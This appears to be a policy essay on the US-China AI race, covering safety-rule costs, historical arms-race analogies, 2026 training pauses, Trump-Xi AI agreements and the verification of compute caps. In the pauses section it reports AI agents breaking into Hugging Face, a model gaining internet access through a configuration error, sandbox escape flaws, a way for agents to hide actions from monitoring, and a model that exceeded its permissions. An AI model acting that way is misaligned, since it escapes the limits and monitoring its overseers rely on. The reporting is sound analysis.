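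Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true figure to about 1 per cent. Alexander adds another 1 per cent for the rules he expects campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

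He assumes America has ten times China's computing power. If safety rules add 2 per cent to the cost of training, an American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best can now train one about 9.8 times the size. By the rule of thumb for compute, this shortens America's lead by about three days.

More recent spending doesn't refute the estimate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, eight times Alexander's allowance for testing, but still less than 1 per cent of a $25 billion training run. The magazine objects that small companies couldn't afford such rules. This is a reasonable worry about competition within America, but it has little bearing on the race with China, because small companies don't build the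 frontier models.

Alexander's best comparison is with chip sales. He cites an estimate that selling advanced chips freely to China would cut the American advantage from somewhere between 10:1 and 30:1 to about 2:1. By the same rule, a drop from 10:1 to 2:1 would set the United States back about seven and a half months, more than its entire current lead. Some of the politicians and officials who said safety rules would hand China the race also supported the sales.

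His figures cover rules about disclosure, testing and auditing. The first three parts of Amodei's proposed law, on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, are rules of that kind. The other two, speed limits and pacing, are meant to slow companies down, so nobody can defend them by citing Alexander's figure of three days. He explicitly leaves out a pause, and says that most people who want one want China to join. He also leaves out laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would burden every school, hospital and small business that used AI to make decisions. He thinks such laws could do more harm to America's position, since China hopes to win by putting AI to use.

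Delay is the weakest part of the estimate. If a government inspector held up a finished model for a month, the delay could be ten times Alexander's three days, even if the inspection was cheap. But some safety rules would help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a single theft could shrink America's lead by more than all the testing would.

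### Making restraint believable

A country that slows down alone may also hope to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how America could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. "Restraint" in the paper means only that promise. The paper does not cover decisions to build the AI slowly or not at all, but these run into many of the same difficulties.

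A government can easily say things it doesn't mean, so one that wants others to believe it usually has to accept some loss. Patell and Guest sort these losses by when they occur and whether the government can avoid them.

| Signal | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Reputation, but only if the state breaks its word | The gains from domination may be larger, and nobody may be left who can punish the state |
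| Sunk costs | Resources spent now, whatever happens | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
| Instalment costs | Resources spent later, whatever happens | The same |
| Reducible costs, such as assets placed in escrow | A deposit, which the state gets back if it keeps its word | The deposit may be too small, and hardly anyone has tried it |
| Foreclosure, which removes the option | Useful abilities that the AI has to lose | Engineers can't yet do it reliably, and rivals can't easily check it |

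Suppose a state would gain *G* by dominating its rival but lose *P* by breaking a pledge. The pledge holds only when *P* is greater than *G*. A sunk cost *S* doesn't affect the choice because it is lost either way, leaving the state with −*S* if it keeps its word and *G* − *S* if it doesn't. A deposit *D* works better because the state forfeits it only by breaking the pledge, ending up with 0 if it keeps its word and *G* − *D* if it doesn't. But *D* must still be greater than *G*, and few things America could deposit would be worth as much as dominating the world.

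Officials may leave or change their minds about any promise of this kind. Also, a penalty for breaking it that looks severe today might look trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger.

Foreclosure would avoid these problems if it worked. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, or build chips that limit what a model can do. But users still talk models into breaking their rules, and the chips might take several years to develop. Beijing would also need to know that the models it had heard of were harmless and that America had no secret ones. Even a harmless model might help scientists invent a weapon or help build a successor without these limits.

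Patell and Guest think no single measure is adequate, but that several together might be, because a rival that is unsure whether domination is possible needs less reassurance than one that is certain. The government in the earlier example gives even odds to each of the four conditions for a worthwhile attack, and so a one-in-sixteen chance to all four. If American promises persuade it that the chance of America using its lead to dominate is a quarter rather than a half, the total falls to one in thirty-two, and attacking becomes half as attractive. The promises would also only need to last until the rival caught up.

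The first Chinese reactions to pacing were not encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. This suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants America to slow down only as far as its lead allows and wants to hold China back with chip controls. Beijing would learn little about American intentions from a slowdown that left the American lead intact. It would be more convincing if Washington let Chinese companies narrow the gap and didn't react, but that would use up the lead that made the slowdown safe.

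### The hydrogen bomb

The United States once considered holding back alone from building a hydrogen bomb. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

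The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. At the end of October all eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". They hoped America could set an example by limiting how destructive war might become. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

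The committee's proposal did not depend on the Soviets following America's example. The majority argued that if the Soviets built the weapon anyway, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries would probably be able to detect a test. The committee also wanted America to produce more atomic bombs, so it was not proposing that America fall behind in every weapon.

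President Truman decided the other way on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. According to a State Department aide's later account, he asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said yes, he replied that in that case America had no choice. The committee had also asked what America would lose if the gap became real, and had concluded that it would lose little.

Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and later a dissident, had joined the project in 1948. America tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller bomb with some of the same features in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

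In his memoirs, published in 1990, Sakharov wrote that nothing would have persuaded Stalin and his circle to give up the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have tried to exploit it. Sakharov did not take part in Stalin's decisions, but he knew the programme from the inside as a scientist at a secret laboratory. He also sympathised with Oppenheimer's motives and had no obvious reason to excuse Truman. His judgement is strong evidence that the Soviets would not have matched American restraint in 1950, but much weaker evidence about governments less suspicious than Stalin's.

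It doesn't show that Truman was right, because the majority's case didn't depend on the Soviets stopping. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could have waited for the Soviet test of 1953 before starting in earnest, and would still have had a large hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets. By 1953 America also had over a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviets had about a hundred. York was writing with hindsight, and in 1950 nobody knew how quickly the Soviets would succeed. His argument is still persuasive, because a country with that many atomic bombs could have survived getting the hydrogen bomb a year or two after the Soviets.

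A plan to slow AI within the American lead would work for a while even if China carried on, and in that respect it resembles the majority's advice. A longer slowdown depends on China slowing too, and Sakharov's judgement is a reason not to assume that it would. Washington would also have less warning of failure than it had with the first Soviet atomic bomb. An American aircraft picked up fallout from that bomb within a week of the test, but a Chinese company could overtake the best American model months before it released anything.

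## Why is a race hard to stop once it has begun?

People who enter a race gain new reasons to stay in it. They have spent money, hired lobbyists and sold to the army, and when their rivals are close, every month of delay weakens their position. In AI these pressures have made stopping hard but not impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026, though never for long.

In the Chinese idiom *qi hu nan xia*, someone riding a tiger finds it hard to get off. This is closer to the present state of AI than the old saying that whoever rides a tiger cannot dismount. Companies and governments also have more ordinary reasons for staying in the race than a rider's fear of being eaten, and people in other races have sometimes overcome them.

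### Money already spent

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned early in 2026 to spend $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Tom's Hardware put the total at about $725 billion after the companies reported their first-quarter results. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to spend a little more than $53 billion over three years.

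A company can be right to keep running a data centre that it should never have built, because the construction money is already spent and the centre may still earn more than it costs to run. Suppose one costs $50 billion to build and $5 billion a year to run, and earns $9 billion a year for six years. It loses $26 billion overall, so it isn't worth building. Once it exists, though, closing it means giving up $4 billion a year.

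This gives companies more reason to keep selling AI than to keep making it stronger. The same chips can run existing models for paying customers, so a company that stopped training new models would still have a use for its data centers. Its investors might be less satisfied, because they invested in the expectation of growth.

Governments have abandoned expensive races before. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner because Britain and France were building Concorde. Congress cut off funding in March 1971, even though the government had spent roughly a billion dollars, airlines had reserved more than a hundred aircraft, and both Concorde and a Soviet rival were already flying. Concorde carried passengers for 27 years but never earned back its development cost, so the United States could do without a supersonic airliner of its own.

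Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the largest listing in history. Eleven days later, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model. Anthropic had already collected the investors' money, so we don't know whether it could have raised as much after the announcement.

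### Selling the race

Lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That is about 0.02% of the $650 billion investment, so lobbying is a cheap way to protect it.

The fullest account of how companies have used China in this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and two colleagues. Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race draws on it. As early as 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

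In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited it as a reason for every request, including looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and Google used similar language in their replies. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same argument for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won contracts worth up to $249 million. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies also citing the race to oppose antitrust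 and privacy rules.

Companies' motives can only be inferred from what they said, asked for and received. The best evidence of self-interest is that they draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, each suiting its own business. Nvidia, which sells chips, thinks America wins by selling them abroad, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants to deny them chips. At a conference reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes chips, agreed that the most advanced ones should stay under control but saw an opportunity in selling others.

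But people can sincerely believe things that are good for business, and *Transformer* grants that some advocates do. Biden administration officials, for example, talked publicly about ethics, jobs and misinformation, but privately told reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Officials who were only using China as a pretext would have talked about China in public and given their other reasons in private.

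The advocates are also partly right. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and several Chinese founders say they want AGI. *Big AI subsidizes the Left*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, tells Republicans that the Chinese challenge is real but that they shouldn't confuse it with pressure from AI companies. That advice seems sensible, and it applies equally to Democrats.

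Companies may not have started the fear either. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, traces it largely to officials and policy experts who treat AI as a matter of national security. *Transformer*'s main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy, as the article discloses.

Talk of a race can help create one, whoever started it. The American action plan opens by announcing a race for global dominance. It came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

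Lobbyists have lost some important votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the ban, and Senator Ted Cruz had championed it. At the *Axios* conference that September, Cruz was still arguing that beating China should come before regulation. California enacted its safety law, SB 53, the same month.

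### When the army wants it

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth published an AI strategy in January 2026 that aims to make the American armed forces "AI-first". He wants them to have new models within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. Once officers have planned around the newest model, any delay to the next one becomes a military problem, and the AI companies have a powerful customer arguing against delay.

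In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The armed forces evidently found Claude hard to replace at once, but Trump was willing to make them replace it. He could do so because other companies were keen to take over, so the dispute is better evidence of dependence on one supplier than of dependence on AI.

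Armed forces have occasionally given up a whole class of weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after the army had worked on them for more than 25 years, partly because his advisers saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon does see military uses for AI, which makes it harder to give up.

### The Manhattan Project after the German bomb

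According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI in 2024. The original Manhattan Project is a strange model for a race, because for its last eight months the Americans knew that Germany, the opponent they had set out to beat, was not close to building a bomb.

The project began because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944 Allied troops took Strasbourg, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was investigating the German programme, found papers there showing it was years behind. In his 1947 memoir, *Alsos*, he recalled telling an army colleague it was wonderful that America wouldn't have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

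Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared Germany would build a bomb. He told his story in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). At a dinner in March 1944, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, the head of the British team told him that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

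Rotblat thought the most common reason the others stayed was curiosity. After years of work on the bomb, they wanted to see whether it would go off. Some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer later testified that they had never "worked harder at the speedup" than after Germany surrendered. The money already spent was another reason to continue. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first proposed the project, said the future secretary of state James Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

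Carrying on may still have been right. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using the bomb there in September 1944, before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg. But Rotblat had joined because of the threat of a German bomb, and the *p* for that threat in the inequality *p* × *L* > *C* had dropped almost to zero. The people in charge already had another *L*, from the war with Japan, and never had to stop and argue for it.

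The goal of the AI race has changed in much the same way. According to *Transformer*, Biden's officials restricted chip sales because they feared China would reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers don't believe AGI is close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for selling chips to China. Much of Washington's chip policy changed with the goal, but the race continued.

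Sacks's goal may be the better one, but losing customers to Huawei is a much smaller *L* than living under a permanent Chinese hegemony. The danger of losing control of a powerful model is the same under either goal. Anybody who accepted that danger to avoid Chinese hegemony ought to reconsider whether it is worth accepting to avoid losing customers.

### What a lost month costs

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. By Amodei's figures, then, Anthropic has more to fear from OpenAI than from DeepSeek when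 it pauses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter claim, that the actual AGI race is among companies based mostly in the United States.

How far a pause sets one side back also depends on how fast everyone is moving. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, a rival that keeps working through a six-week pause ends up with a model that handles tasks 15 per cent longer. With a doubling every four months, the tasks are 27 per cent longer. If automated research cut the doubling time to a month, they would be 2.6 times as long. A pause therefore sets a side back further just as models become more dangerous, which is a strong argument for agreeing on one early.

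A company that considers itself careful has another reason to stay in the race, which is that it can influence its competitors. Amodei wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract recruits and customers and other companies copy them. He admits that this works better if Anthropic is at the front, and that being there speeds up the whole field. Companies do compete for staff, so the influence is real. But every company can consider itself the responsible one, and if they all do, none will feel that it ought to drop out.

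### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Two leading companies still stopped something several times within the next ten months, although the policy change had made it reasonable to predict that none would stop for anything.

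| When | Who | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of that kind | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks, and hacking tests run by outsiders | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
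| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently still held back on 18 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's August pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Some smaller training continued, and the company said it had ["temporarily slowed the pace of scaling"](#) while it tightened security.

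Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier training after the breach, and carries the company's statement. Even then, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to keep advancing and to prepare for similar systems built elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

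The September pause was broader. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The public learned of the restart three weeks later. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified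 the fixes.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI confirms in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held the model back, and says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI's pauses are only modest evidence that companies can resist a race. Each followed an embarrassing accident, and a second Hugging Face incident might have set the company back far more than 11 days. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving models to work such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays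 model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Smaller research continues, and Anthropic still sells its current models. UA.News reports that the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

Six weeks is about a fifth of America's seven-month lead over China. No company has yet paused long enough to lose its place in the race, so nobody knows whether any company would.

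OpenAI complains that it must make these decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But Anthropic's old promise also sounded firm until keeping it looked likely to hurt the company.

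### Employees and the president

Employees in the industry have supported slowing down in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Scientists' letters have a poor record of persuading governments. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but Truman apparently never saw the petition.

AI researchers have more leverage than Szilard had, because their employers can't easily replace them and rival companies would hire them immediately. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. But those employees were defending the value of their shares as well as their boss, and a long pause would probably cost them money.

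Trump has refused to slow the industry down. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Companies can still choose to slow down without a government order. OpenAI's most capable models were idle that same day, partway through an 11-day pause. Trump's refusal matters more for a long, industry-wide pause, which might need the government's help with competition law. His refusal may not last. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

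### What nobody can take back

A technology can be uninvented to some extent, although people often say it can't. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that much of the skill of building a bomb depends on the people who do it, and would fade if they stopped training successors. Something like this happened with a material codenamed Fogbank, which the United States used in some of its warheads. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, relearning how to make it took years, because few records had been kept and nearly all the experts had left.

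AI knowledge is harder to lose because so much of it is software. No government could track down every copy of an open-weight model, and the best of these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. So even if every company stopped training tomorrow, the world would keep AI close to today's level indefinitely, and hackers could still use it.

That limits how far back anyone can go, but it doesn't force anyone to build the next model. Only a few companies have enough chips to build it. Stopping would become much harder if better methods or cheaper chips let thousands of groups train a frontier model, because any one of them could keep the race going by refusing to stop.

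Stopping the race would become impossible if an AI system could keep people from switching it off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from able to do that.

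## Could the two governments agree on limits and keep them?

The two governments could probably keep small promises, such as warning each other about AI accidents, and in 2026 they began to make some. A cap on how powerful AI models may become would be much harder to keep, because neither government could yet be confident that the other was obeying it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In Washington in September they set up the dialogue and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Americans, they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

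The two governments' statements about September are nearly identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both mean AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

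China's commerce ministry also said that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that a first session had already taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two men meet often and have their presidents' attention. But a quarrel over tariffs or soybeans could easily interrupt their work on AI.

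The agreement in Shenzhen is much less solid. Bessent announced it on television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control" but doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but it is hard to hold his government to a promise it has never published.

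| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | State at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | On "super intelligence", next session by November | On AI, led by the trade negotiators | At least one session held, according to China |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents | No public sign that it is working |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen | Only that AI should stay under human control | Nothing in writing |

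None of this is legally binding, and there are no inspections or penalties.

Bessent also described the military promise in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A warship that shoots down incoming missiles automatically would break the first rule but probably not the second. The second would also let an officer approve the launch of a thousand drones and leave each one to choose its own target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

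Even a strict rule might achieve little in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He said the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies. The American military is also expanding its use of AI and drones, and in September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for this purpose, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

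Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but much clearer promise in November 2024, that humans would control the decision that matters most, whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that promise in writing.

### Who answers the phone?

The incident channel could be valuable if runaway AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, a scenario raised by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. It isn't clear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI took about a week to find out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were probably its own. A government would need to hear from its companies before it could warn anybody else.

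Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November but did not say whether it was operational, VOA noted. Its scope was still unclear after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

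A channel also has to stay open during a dispute. In August 2022, China suspended a military hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two militaries are now trying again with a new working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreements.

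### Trump, Xi and global rules

At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, again meaning AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Xi wants more rules, at least in public, and China wants the United Nations to have a central role in making them, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

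Trump has not ruled out a deal with China alone. Frudd reports that after the summit Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap on frontier training would probably destroy that much value today, because investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that their models will keep improving.

The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Little in the published agenda points to limits on AI. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* explains that the American hosts have built it around deregulation, energy and technological innovation, which includes AI.

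### What would a cap count?

A cap on frontier AI has to limit something inspectors can count, because they can't tell how capable a data centre's models are by looking at the building. The usual candidates are chips, data centres and large training runs.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model above 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips needed for a run is

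chips = operations ÷ (speed of each chip × time).

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 29,000 of them. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town.

| What to count | How to check it | How to cheat |
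|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, software that reports a chip's location | Smuggle chips, or make them in an undeclared factory |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, electricity and cooling equipment, visits | Use an underground site, or spread the chips over many ordinary buildings |
| Training runs | Records kept by the chips, which inspectors check against the developer's account | Tamper with the records, split up the run, or disguise it as other work |

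Chips are the best place to start because only a few very expensive factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on ASML's machines. An agreement could require each new chip to be registered as it leaves the factory. China would also have to open its own chip plants to inspection, and the United States would have to tell China where its chips had gone.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that is computed from the model's internal numbers but doesn't reveal them. The developer would keep a record of the training and give inspectors an account of it. The inspectors would take the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that they matched the account. They could also repeat a small part of the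 training to see whether it produced the result the developer claimed.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction *f* of the chips has worked on a forbidden run, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips will include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one chip in a hundred took part, checking 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one, whether the country has thirty thousand chips or three million. But this works only for chips on the inspectors' list.

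### How to get round the inspectors

Any list of chips drawn up today would miss many of them, because companies that bought smuggled chips are unlikely to report the serial numbers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as good as H100s, they would be enough for nearly five runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

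A cheat could also divide a training run among many sites. Splitting 29,000 chips among 29 buildings would leave each drawing about 1.4 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial district. Training a model on chips in distant buildings used to be hard, because the chips had to exchange results constantly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, which in a small experiment matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model on computers on three continents. That run showed that the method works, but it took only about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the Californian threshold, so it didn't show that anyone could train a frontier model that way.

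Better algorithms would be the hardest problem, because they would weaken a cap even if everybody obeyed it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. To hold capability steady, a cap that starts at *C* would have to fall after *t* months to

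*C* × 2^(−*t*/8).

After two years it would be an eighth of its original size. A cheat would then need only about 3,600 H100s for 100 days, using 5 megawatts. The cap would become harder to enforce every year unless the agreement also restricted research into better algorithms. Both governments would find such research hard to police, because it can be done on a whiteboard.

Counting training operations also misses some ways models improve. A company can distil a stronger model into a smaller one with far less computation than it took to train the original. Reinforcement learning is easy to miss because most of it looks like a model answering customers to somebody monitoring the chips.

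The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop superintelligence altogether, has tried to deal with these problems by proposing very low limits. Its 2025 draft of an international agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor nearly every group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. This would leave a wide margin for error, but inspectors would have to find much smaller violations. Fewer than 300 H100s, which would fit in a large basement, could do a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

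### Which tools exist today?

Satellites can already find the largest data centres. Intelligence agencies can follow chip shipments and electricity contracts, and recruit spies. Some Nvidia chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and running approved software. In late 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could report roughly where its chips were, though customers could choose whether to install it.

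Neither government has a monitor it could trust inside the other's data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that states could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the devices had not been built, or nobody had seriously tried to break them.

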